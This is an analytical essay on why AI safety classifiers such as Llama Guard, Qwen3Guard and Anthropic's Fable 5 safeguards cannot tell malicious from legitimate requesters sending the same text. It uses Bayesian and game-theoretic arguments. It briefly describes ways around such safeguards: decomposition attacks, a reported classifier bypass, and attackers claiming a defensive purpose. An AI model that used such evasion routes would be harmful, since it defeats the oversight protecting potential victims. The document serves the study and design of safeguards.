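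It is less clear how well nationality separated safe use from unsafe use. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the technique works the same for Americans as for anyone else. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Excluding foreigners might still have reduced the risk if the government was mainly worried about foreign adversaries, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

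Companies can close this kind of gap if they prepare for it. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that AI developers and their customers now need to consider internal controls for assessing users' nationality. A company that had checked passports at sign-up could have kept its American customers connected on the evening of 12 June. There is no similar official record of what a user plans to do with an answer about a server.

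## Why the same text cannot reveal different purposes

Without a record of intent to consult, a company has to infer intent from what the requester sends. The argument that no reading of the server question can tell the administrator from the intruder has three premises:

1. The system chooses its response using only the text it receives.
2. Some legitimate requesters and some malicious ones send the same text.
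3. The right response depends on which of them sent it.

If all three hold, the system will sometimes respond wrongly. It can answer both people or refuse both. It can also toss a coin, but then they both face the same coin. ("Malicious" requesters here are those with harmful intent, and "legitimate" covers everyone else.)

The third premise is true of any dual-use request. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

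The second premise is a claim about how people write. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to a model's refusals, pairs the same query with a benign scenario and a malicious one. For a question about lighting a fire without matches, the benign scenario is that the person is preparing for a camping trip. But researchers invented these pairs, so they don't show how often real people with different purposes send the same message.

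*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,727 prompts about security and privacy from real conversations. The researchers report that in borderline cases the questions of attackers and defenders look alike, which leaves a model with "little surface signal" to separate them. For example, one user, writing as a security consultant, asked for the top 100 exploits for a web browser in order to fix them, but an attacker could use the same list.

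The company partly controls whether the first premise holds, because it can give the system information beyond the text. We have to quantify the argument to see how much more information the system would need.

### Bayes' rule and identical messages

The share of requests that are malicious, before any evidence about a particular one, is the base rate. Bayes' rule combines it with how often each group sends a given text *x*:

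P(malicious | *x*) = *b* × P(*x* | malicious) ÷ [*b* × P(*x* | malicious) + (1 − *b*) × P(*x* | legitimate)]

Here *b* is the base rate, and P(*x* | malicious) is the probability that a malicious requester sends exactly this text. If the two groups are equally likely to send it, those probabilities cancel and the right-hand side reduces to *b*. Suppose one security request in 10,000 is malicious. Reading the server question leaves the best estimate of the probability that its sender is malicious at one in 10,000.

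When people with different purposes write the same text, intent is non-identifiable from it, meaning that no amount of computation can recover the intent from the available data. A detector can also miss intent because it is too weak to find a clue that the text does contain. That is a separate limit, discussed later along with adversaries who choose their wording.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a request is malicious after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the evidence is from a malicious requester than from a legitimate one. A text that both kinds of requester are equally likely to send has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

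Exact equality is probably rare, but the argument holds without it, because a small difference in wording hardly helps identify malicious requests when they are rare. If intruders are twice as likely as administrators to phrase the question in a certain way, that phrasing raises the probability that the asker is an intruder from one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000.

### A limit on every detector

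A detector's performance across all the messages people send has a limit that depends only on how much the two groups' writing differs.

A simple detector amounts to a list of texts that set off an alarm. Its true-positive rate is the share of malicious requests on the list, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests on it. The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest gap that any list at all could produce between those two shares. It runs from 0, when both groups write identically, to 1, when they never send the same text. The detector's own list cannot have a larger gap than the largest possible one, so:

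true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Detectors that raise an alarm at random for some texts obey the same limit, since they only average over several lists.

Here is an illustration with invented figures, in which people send only three messages about a server.

| Message | Share of legitimate requests | Share of malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| How do I find weaknesses in this server? | 50% | 40% |
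| How do I update this server? | 45% | 30% |
| How do I get into this server without the owner noticing? | 5% | 30% |

The best list contains only the third message. It catches 30% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, so the total variation distance is 0.25. Adding the first message would catch 70% of malicious requests but flag 55% of legitimate ones, shrinking the gap to 15 points. If one sender in 10,000 is malicious, a person who sends the third message has only about a six in 10,000 chance of being malicious. The other senders might include testers whom the owner has hired to see whether the staff notice.

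A detector can also reach this limit, at least in theory. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a mathematical paper about finding hidden patterns in networks, uses the standard result that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the total variation distance. In the example, the best detector misses 70% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, for a total of 75%. If the distance were 0, the total would be 100%, and a detector that ignored the text would do as well as any other.

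*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the bound to monitors that watch AI agents for failures. Such a monitor usually receives selected variables, counters and records from a run. If healthy and failing runs produce the same data, no detector restricted to that data can tell them apart.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that tries to tell AI-written text from human writing. As models come to write more like people, the distance between the two kinds of text shrinks and all such detectors get worse. Detector designers can at least query an AI system as often as they like to learn how it writes, but a company trying to detect intent can't collect messages on demand from people known to be planning break-ins.

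### When malicious requests are rare

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged requests, 95 (0.9%) are malicious. This example is generous about the detector's accuracy. By the bound above, such a detector can exist only if the total variation distance is at least 0.94, so the two groups would have to write in almost completely different ways.

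An alarm from this detector is 95 times as probable for a malicious request as for a legitimate one, so its likelihood ratio is 95. The alarm multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 95, from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 105. For a flagged request to be equally likely to be malicious or legitimate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999. A detector that still caught 95% of malicious requests could then raise only 95 false alarms among 999,900 legitimate requests, or about one in 10,500.

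Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and falsely flags one record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering its detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to about 58%. If it still catches every intrusion but falsely flags one record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

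Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. The same is true in the example of a million requests, where catching all 100 malicious requests instead of 95 would leave the share of correct alarms at about 1%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to nearly 9%.

Axelsson's main worry was a human operator who learns to ignore the alarms. An automatic system keeps refusing flagged requests, so false alarms instead harm the people it turns away, about 105 legitimate requesters for every malicious one. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A company that refuses every flagged request is in effect judging that answering one malicious requester does more harm than refusing 105 legitimate ones. That judgment seems easy to defend for some questions about dangerous viruses but is much harder to defend for a question about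 the security of one server.

All of this depends on the base rate of malicious requests, which nobody has measured well. Kim and colleagues classed 31 of the 450 prompts they examined closely, or 6.9%, as harmful or offensive. If 6.9% of requests really were malicious, about 88% of the illustrative detector's alarms would be correct. But the 6.9% can't serve as an estimate of the base rate, because the sample took 50 prompts from each of nine categories, regardless of how common each was, and excluded conversations already flagged as toxic. The researchers also judged what the prompts asked for rather than what the users planned to do. A company could put the base rate at one in 100 or one in 100,000 and have little evidence against either.

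### Projects made of ordinary requests

A harmful project can consist entirely of requests that look harmless. Wybitul describes "decomposition attacks", in which someone splits a question that a system would refuse into a series of mundane ones that it will answer. One might hope that the series as a whole would reveal the harmful purpose.

If the messages are independent, small differences add up slowly. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses the bound that the total variation distance between two series of independent observations is at most the sum of the distances between individual observations. Twenty messages with a distance of 0.01 each therefore give a total of at most 0.2. If the distance for each message is zero, the total is zero for any number of messages. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a related result, that reliable detection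 takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples when the distance is δ. That is about 100 messages for a distance of 0.1 and about 10,000 for a distance of 0.01.

Messages within a project are not independent, which helps the detector. Administrators often ask how to find weaknesses in a server. They also ask how to delete its logs, usually because the disk is full. Intruders might ask each question just as often, so neither question alone would distinguish them from administrators. But asking both about the same server within an hour is much more common among intruders. A detector could catch this combination only by reading the whole conversation instead of judging each message separately.

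In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed a way to measure the largest number of steps a person can take before an observer can be sure of their goal. They take a set of possible goals, work out the shortest routes to each, and find the longest opening stretch that a route to one goal can share with a route to another. They call the length of this stretch the "worst case distinctiveness" of the setting.

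Their example is an airport with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. Passengers to either gate can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn left or right, so the worst case distinctiveness is 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 by making passengers choose a side at the start, without lengthening anyone's shortest route.

The administrator might ask what software the server runs, which known flaws affect that version, and how to check whether one of them is present. The intruder needs the same three answers. Their questions differ only at the fourth, where the administrator asks how to repair the flaw and the intruder asks how to use it. The worst case distinctiveness is therefore 3.

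Keren and colleagues prove that the routes to two goals can be identical all the way to the nearer goal. Suppose a server's owner has hired a tester to break in and write a report. The tester takes the same steps as an intruder until the break-in is complete, and only then writes the report. The intruder therefore succeeds before anything distinguishes the two.

Recognizing intent late does more harm in a conversation than in an airport. A passenger gains nothing from the first four steps, but each answer from a language model is useful as soon as it arrives. By the time the fourth question reveals the intruder, the model has already explained how to find the flaw. Barriers are also harder to place in a conversation. The airport barrier works because some of the shortest routes separate early, and it closes the others. An administrator who needs to know whether a particular flaw is present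 has to check for it, and no equally short route skips that step.

The airport model also assumes that people take a shortest route, that their actions have predictable results, and that the observer sees every step. Later papers relax some of these assumptions:

- *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps a person can take before the part that the observer sees reveals the goal, and proposes adding sensors to bring the number down.
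- *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* covers people who take a longer route, whether by mistake or on purpose.
- *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the measure to models of human behaviour, such as people who give too much weight to immediate rewards.

Missing observations matter most for a chatbot, which sees only the conversation. If an administrator and an intruder ask the same three questions and then know what to do, neither asks a fourth, and the chatbot cannot tell from the conversation which of them it helped.

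### Behaviour and what people want

Even an observer who saw everything would have to make some assumptions to infer aims from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes and biases.

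Even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since whatever the person values, some planner would turn those values into the same behaviour. An administrator who repairs a server every week may want it to be secure and be good at the job, or may want it ruined and be perfectly incompetent at ruining it.

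The second explanation sounds absurd, but preferring simple explanations, the usual way to rule out absurd ones, does little to rule it out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to that program. An explanation in which the person values nothing and just happens to behave this way is about as simple as any can be, and is probably shorter than a realistic account of human wants and human error.

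Economists have a milder version of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that assume people do choose what they expect to be best for them. Many reward functions still fit the same choices, because choices show only how much better one option is than another, taking future consequences into account. Reward functions that fit equally well can predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

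Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming they know the value of one action in each situation, or by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments. A chatbot could try a crude version of the second method by offering to repair the flaw without describing it. But many honest testers, like the intruder, would not be satisfied with that.

Mindermann and Armstrong's argument is a poor basis for the case about the server question. The possibilities they cannot rule out are mostly ones that nobody takes seriously, and people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree. They attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. With those assumptions, an observer who saw the intruder copy the customer database and offer it for sale could easily work out the aim. The server question is difficult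 because the system hasn't seen any of this behaviour, and better assumptions about human nature would not supply it.

### When wording and context do help

In practice, malicious requesters often reveal their purpose in what they write. The prompts that Kim and colleagues classed as harmful include a request for the best way to gather information about a contact without their knowledge and a request for a file that runs programs as an administrator without administrator privileges. Across all users of a model, the total variation distance between malicious and benign prompts is clearly above zero, so a detector that reads the text can catch a fair number of malicious users.

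This is a good reason to have such a detector, but it doesn't help with requests that look ordinary. Suppose 60% of malicious requesters write things that no legitimate person would, while the other 40% write exactly as legitimate people do. A detector can catch the 60% without any false alarms. To catch 95%, it must also flag seven-eighths of the malicious messages that look ordinary, and since legitimate requesters write the same messages, it will flag seven-eighths of theirs too. Better engineering can't separate identical messages, though a company whose detector easily caught the first 60% may expect it to.

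Another reply is that evidence can be useful without being conclusive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes this point about computer networks. Because few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms would make the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting for further signals before acting.

Weak signals can combine into strong ones. If the company in the earlier example had a second detector, equally accurate and with independent errors, the two together would flag about 90 malicious requests and 100 legitimate ones, which is close to even odds. Independence is hard to achieve, because two classifiers that read the same message tend to make the same mistakes. When the message is equally common among malicious and legitimate requests, each classifier's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does any combination of them. Waiting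 for more evidence is also less useful for a language model than for a network monitor, unless the model withholds its answer in the meantime.

The most promising reply is to reject the first premise and give the system more context. More evidence never reduces the total variation distance and often increases it. As *Blind to What They Can Fix* points out, the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records. So the bound for a detector that reads one message doesn't apply to a detector that also sees the conversation, the files, and the account's history.

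Some of this context will be missing or unhelpful. Kim and colleagues checked 171 security and privacy prompts and found that only 10 depended on the surrounding conversation for their meaning, though the rest of a conversation might still hold clues about the user. Even ten pages of technical detail about the server would leave the likelihood ratio at 1 if an intruder who had studied the server could write the same pages. A signed contract that names the server is better evidence if intruders seldom have one to attach.

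## What safeguard classifiers actually label

Most of the safeguard classifiers that companies run on messages and answers sort text by content, and few are designed to infer what the requester plans to do. A flag therefore usually means that the text resembles the examples in one of the company's categories.

### How Llama Guard judges a conversation

Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers, is convenient to study because Meta publishes both the models and their instructions. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, a small language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* documents the latest version, from April 2025, which has 12 billion parameters and can also classify images that come with text.

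To get a judgment, a developer sends the classifier four things:

1. A task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. A policy, which lists categories of unsafe content, with or without a description of each.
3. The conversation, with labels that show which side wrote each message.
4. Instructions on how to format the verdict.

The default policy has 14 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, elections, indiscriminate weapons and specialised advice. Hacking comes under non-violent crimes, along with fraud and theft. Each category description in Meta's documentation begins with "Responses that", and the one for non-violent crimes covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. The policy therefore describes what an answer would do, even when the classifier is checking a question. None of the categories depends on what the requester plans to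 do, and the classifier receives only the person's text and the label "User".

Safeguard classifiers judge questions and answers separately. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires developers to leave out the chatbot's reply when checking a user's message, but to include the user's message as context when checking a reply. In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

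Checking the question catches problems before the main model writes anything, while checking the answer gives the main model a chance to handle an alarming question well. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering questions prevented more violations than filtering answers but also led to more refusals.

The verdict is the word "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict comes with a list of the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the documentation for the previous version, explains that developers can use the first word's probability as an "unsafe" score and flag anything that scores above a threshold they choose.

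Suppose the server question gets a score of 0.3. A developer who takes the more likely word will get "safe", while one who flags everything above 0.2 will block the question. Lowering the threshold flags more text, both unsafe and safe. But the question gets the same score whether the administrator or the intruder asks it, so any threshold flags both or neither.

### What the scores measure

Developers judge a classifier partly by its precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and its recall, the share of unsafe texts that it flags. Inan and colleagues plotted one against the other for every threshold and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The 2023 model scored 0.945 on its own test set, 0.847 on a set of prompts from OpenAI, and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with a chatbot. Each test set defines unsafe content differently,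 so the scores are hard to compare.

On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4 flags 69% of the answers Meta counts as unsafe and 11% of those it counts as safe, so it is about six times as likely to flag an unsafe answer as a safe one. This likelihood ratio is for unsafe content, and the ratio for malicious users could be quite different.

A classifier's score depends heavily on the test. When Meta released Llama Guard 3, it reported an F1 score of 94% on its own test of English answers. On the English answers in Meta's own later test for version 4, the older model's score works out to 53%. A company that wanted a known error rate, as a carmaker does for a rain sensor, would have to measure it on its own traffic and under its own policy.

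### Intent that people write down

A few labels do mention intent. Under the policy Inan and colleagues wrote in 2023, people who "express or imply an intent to harm themselves" should receive only links to health resources. Any other answer, even a supportive one, counts as inappropriate.

OpenAI's free moderation tool has a category called "self-harm/intent", which the developer guide, *Moderation*, defines as content in which "the speaker expresses that they are engaging or intend to engage" in self-harm. That definition covers a character's farewell letter pasted in by a novelist, but not an ordinary question about medicines from a person who plans to harm themselves.

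The category is still useful because people in distress often have a reason to say what they intend, and a mistaken flag does the novelist little harm if the result is a helpline number. The tool is also reasonably good at spotting such statements. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.826 for self-harm intent, compared with 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These figures date from the model's release in September 2024, but OpenAI was still documenting the model in June 2026.

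Someone planning a crime has the opposite incentive, and the tool has no category for intent to commit one. Its closest category, "illicit", covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and OpenAI gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example. A thief could type that phrase, but so could a shop manager preparing a training session. The tool's score of 0.747 in this category measures how well it recognises such content, not how well it identifies users who intend to commit a crime.

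Two other details in the guide show how closely these labels follow content. A still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is correct because the category includes depictions. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing to help with. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

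Researchers sometimes ask for intent more directly. The 2026 paper *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* includes a prompt that tells a language model to classify "user intent" from the text of a query alone. The model must output 0 if the intent is definitely benign, 1 if definitely malicious, and 0.5 if it is unclear and the request might be dual use. The server question should score 0.5, which is a sensible answer.

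### Room for disagreement

A classifier with only two labels has to mark borderline text as either safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A developer can run the classifier in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

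The team had few examples of controversial text, so it used models to label more. It split its training data in half and, on each half, trained some models to lean towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe". The models trained on one half then labelled the other. Where the two kinds of model disagreed, the team relabelled the text as controversial.

The results show how much a "correct" label depends on the policy behind it. On prompts from the Aegis benchmark, the largest version of Qwen3Guard scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation prompts, it scores 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The people who labelled Aegis were evidently stricter than those who labelled OpenAI's set.

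The Qwen Team reports an average F1 score of 90.0% for this version across seven English benchmarks of user prompts, higher than every rival it tested. Llama Guard 4 averages 75.9%, below Llama Guard 3's 79.4%. But the 90.0% comes from choosing whichever mode, and therefore whichever policy, scores higher on each benchmark. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard averages about 86%, four points lower and slightly below the 87.0% for a rival called PolyGuard.

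A developer who knows what an application is for can make that choice sensibly. A security training site might use loose mode, and a homework helper for children might use strict mode. But the choice applies to everyone who uses the application, whatever they intend.

The datasets' labels differ more for prompts than for answers. The Qwen Team suspects that some dataset makers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others prefer to block them. Missing information may also contribute, because someone labeling a prompt can't read the answer and has to imagine what it will contain, and perhaps who wants it.

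### Policies that developers write themselves

Some newer classifiers take a policy from the developer each time they run. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that reason through a written policy before labeling a text. InclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b* also accepts a custom policy.

The first Llama Guard could already adapt its labels to the policy it was given, to some extent, because of how it was trained. Inan and colleagues took messages that violated a category, deleted that category from the policy, and changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". This taught the model to base its label on both the text and the policy supplied with it. For example, a question about illegal drugs counts as safe under a policy that covers only weapons.

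Models still have difficulty following several policies at once. In OpenAI's internal test, a model gets credit for a text only if its labels are right under every policy supplied. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, and a stronger internal OpenAI model scored 52.2%. The test is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only about 47%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform one that reasons from the policy. Because reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own reasoning model should examine.

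With a custom policy, a developer can easily write a rule about intent, such as one that flags questions about a server's weaknesses unless the requester plans to fix them. The classifier would then need evidence of such a plan in the text, and the server question contains none. Its label would be either a guess or the policy's default for missing information.

The rule would work better if the developer added a line from its own records, such as a note that the account belongs to the team that runs the server. The classifier would then apply the rule correctly, but the useful information would come from whoever checked the account.

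### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort cybersecurity work in much more detail than Llama Guard, where hacking is one item in a list of non-violent crimes. In July 2026, Anthropic described four categories of use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, log tampering, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
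| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

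Anthropic orders the capabilities mainly by how far each one favours attackers over defenders. Ransomware is useful almost only to criminals, while installing patches is almost entirely defensive. Anthropic also considers how much damage a capability could do and whether it is openly criminal.

This is a reasonable way to decide which capabilities to offer the public, because that decision affects everyone who might use them. It is less useful for judging one person. Log tampering is in the prohibited category and general server administration is in the benign one, so a question about deleting old logs could belong in either. A classifier has to assign it to one of them, and that label will be wrong either when an administrator asks the question or when an intruder does.

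Requests to find software flaws fall into two categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but sees a benefit in letting it find and fix flaws that many models can already find. A request could therefore move from high risk to low risk because a competitor has released a better model, even if the wording and the requester stay the same.

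The server question could be labeled low or high risk. It looks low risk if answering it takes only a scan of what the server shows to the public, but it is high risk if answering it takes a full penetration test. The wording doesn't make clear which is needed, and that may depend on what is wrong with the server, which neither the classifier nor the administrator knows yet.

Security professionals do the work in the high-risk category every day by imitating attackers. Anthropic in effect trusts its label for this content, but it blocks all of the work because the classifiers lack the context to distinguish the professionals from the attackers.

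### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes even about content, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block more requests from legitimate users and miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, and most of what the classifiers block in the low-risk category falls within it.

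The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A trick that moves a request slightly past the classifier's boundary may unlock only something in the margin, which was unlikely to be harmful anyway. According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June 2026 was such a borderline case and involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic retrained the classifier in response. The new version blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

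A carmaker does something similar when it tests a car in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour but programs it to return control to the driver at 4. The extra millimetre allows for errors in the rain sensor. Anthropic's margin likewise allows for errors in judging how dangerous a request's content is, and it works well for that as long as the company accepts the complaints. But a wider margin doesn't help with uncertainty about intent, because the server question falls inside it for both people or for neither.

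Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", its rules for which content to allow (separate from Claude's own constitution). Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and Anthropic used the new rules to produce training data and retrain the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related interventions fell by about 85% in the company's testing.

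This large improvement came from drawing finer distinctions between topics. People who want help with lab results or a biology course benefit because their questions differ from questions about making pathogens. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so professional researchers in those fields remain blocked. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

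Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some cybersecurity users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from a smaller margin and how much from a more accurate classifier. Legitimate users would welcome either, but only a more accurate classifier would reduce interventions without letting more harmful requests through.

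### What a flag means for the two people

If Llama Guard flags the server question, the company learns that the text scored above its threshold for a category such as non-violent crimes. The company learns even less from a flag by one of Fable 5's classifiers, because the safety margin is meant to catch requests that are probably harmless. Neither flag changes the odds that this sender is an intruder if administrators and intruders are equally likely to send the question.

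A flag is better evidence of a user's intent when the text reveals more about it, as with the question about getting into a server without the owner noticing. A classifier can find such a message among millions, but its label adds nothing to what a careful reader could learn from the text.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence of good intent. An intruder who asks for a polite email to a help desk may not trigger a cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's list of topics outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers includes fraud and social engineering that involve no malware, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some topics on the list.

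### How guesses about intent become labels

A classifier learns what counts as unsafe from labelled examples, and the people who label them rarely know who wrote the text. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took the first message of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, had a model write new replies, and asked Meta's in-house testers to label the 13,997 resulting pairs. The labellers therefore couldn't see the person's later messages, which might have been the best clue to their intent.

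OpenAI removes identifying details from the real-world data it uses to train its moderation model. This is good for privacy but also removes information that might have helped a labeller tell a security professional from a thief.

Some training examples have no requester. The Qwen Team had language models write prompts around keywords such as "TNT", and produced preliminary labels by having several models vote. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic trained Fable 5's new classifiers partly on attacks that automated testers generated. Nobody meant to carry out any of these requests, but "unsafe" is still the right label for many of them because it describes their content.

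Labellers still have to guess at intent when the content is ambiguous. A labeller marking the server question as safe or unsafe will probably imagine who would ask it, and different labellers will imagine different people. ToxicChat deals with disagreement by requiring at least three annotators to agree on a label. That makes the labels more consistent, but the annotators don't know what the author intended.

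For *Paved with True Intents*, expert annotators read each prompt and recorded what they took the user's intent to be. The researchers then gave those labels to a language model as "ground truth" and told it to write a detailed argument for why they were correct, without mentioning in the final version that it had received them. The instructions encouraged the model to consider alternative readings of borderline prompts, but a classifier trained on such arguments still learns to argue persuasively for interpretations that nobody has checked with the users.

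One might try to solve the problem by training on true intentions, supposing that a company could somehow find them out. Imagine that its training data contains *n* copies of the server question, of which *k* came from intruders. The usual training method penalises the classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives every copy the same probability *p* of being malicious, as it must, the total penalty is:

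−*k* log *p* − (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = *k*/*n*. If intruders sent three of 1,000 copies of the server question, the ideal classifier would give every copy a score of 0.003. Perfect labels would teach it how often intruders send the question, which is useful, but it still could not identify the three copies they sent.

No company has labels of what requesters actually intended for its ordinary traffic, so published scores measure agreement with the people or models that labelled the content. An F1 score of 90% is not an estimate of how often a classifier is right about a requester's intent. If labellers tend to imagine an attacker whenever a technical question is blunt, a classifier that wrongly flags blunt administrators will score higher on the test.

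## What a stated purpose is worth as evidence

If a classifier blocks an administrator's blunt question, the administrator will probably try again with an explanation, such as "I run this server and want to fix whatever you find." The request now has a stated purpose, which is a claim about what the answer is for and may be true or false. An intruder can add the same sentence, so its value as evidence depends on how often administrators and intruders each write it.

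### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In the server question, the sender is the requester, who knows their own intent, and the receiver is the company running the model, which either answers or refuses.

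Suppose the company answers 90% of requests that include the explanation and 50% of those that don't. The administrator and the intruder both want an answer, and the explanation takes five seconds to type, so both will include it. The explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the company learns nothing from it. If the company stops rewarding the explanation, people lose their reason to include it, but the company is no better informed. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, lists this among the cases in which cheap talk can't inform anyone, because there are two possible actions and the sender wants the same one whatever the truth is.

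The argument assumes that people with good and bad intentions want the same response. *Let Them Down Easy!* offers some support for that. Its 480 participants each rated eight chatbot answers while imagining a particular reason for asking, sometimes benign and sometimes malicious. They liked full answers best in both roles, and the type of answer affected their ratings far more than the reason did. But they were only playing a part, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took it.

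Real attackers do state false purposes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation whose organisers told the model they were doing defensive testing.

### When interests partly agree

If the sender and the receiver want the same thing, the sender has no reason to lie and the receiver can believe the message. Crawford and Sobel studied the cases between full agreement and outright conflict and found that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

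In an example using a formula from Wolitzky, people's need for technical detail is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The company wants each answer to match the need, but every person wants 0.1 more detail than they need. If the company believed the exact figures people stated, everyone would exaggerate, and the figures would become worthless as evidence.

Two vaguer claims can still be informative. People below 0.3 say "I need a little" and get an answer at 0.15, the average for their group. Everyone else says "I need a lot" and gets 0.65. A person at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both answers, so nobody gains by lying. If everyone wanted 0.25 more than they needed, even these claims would be uninformative, and the company would have to give everybody the same answer.

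The administrator and the intruder may not want exactly the same answer. If the model responds to "I want to fix it" with instructions for installing updates and closing unused connections, an intruder who falsely gives that reason will get little use from the answer, even though the company still doesn't know who is asking.

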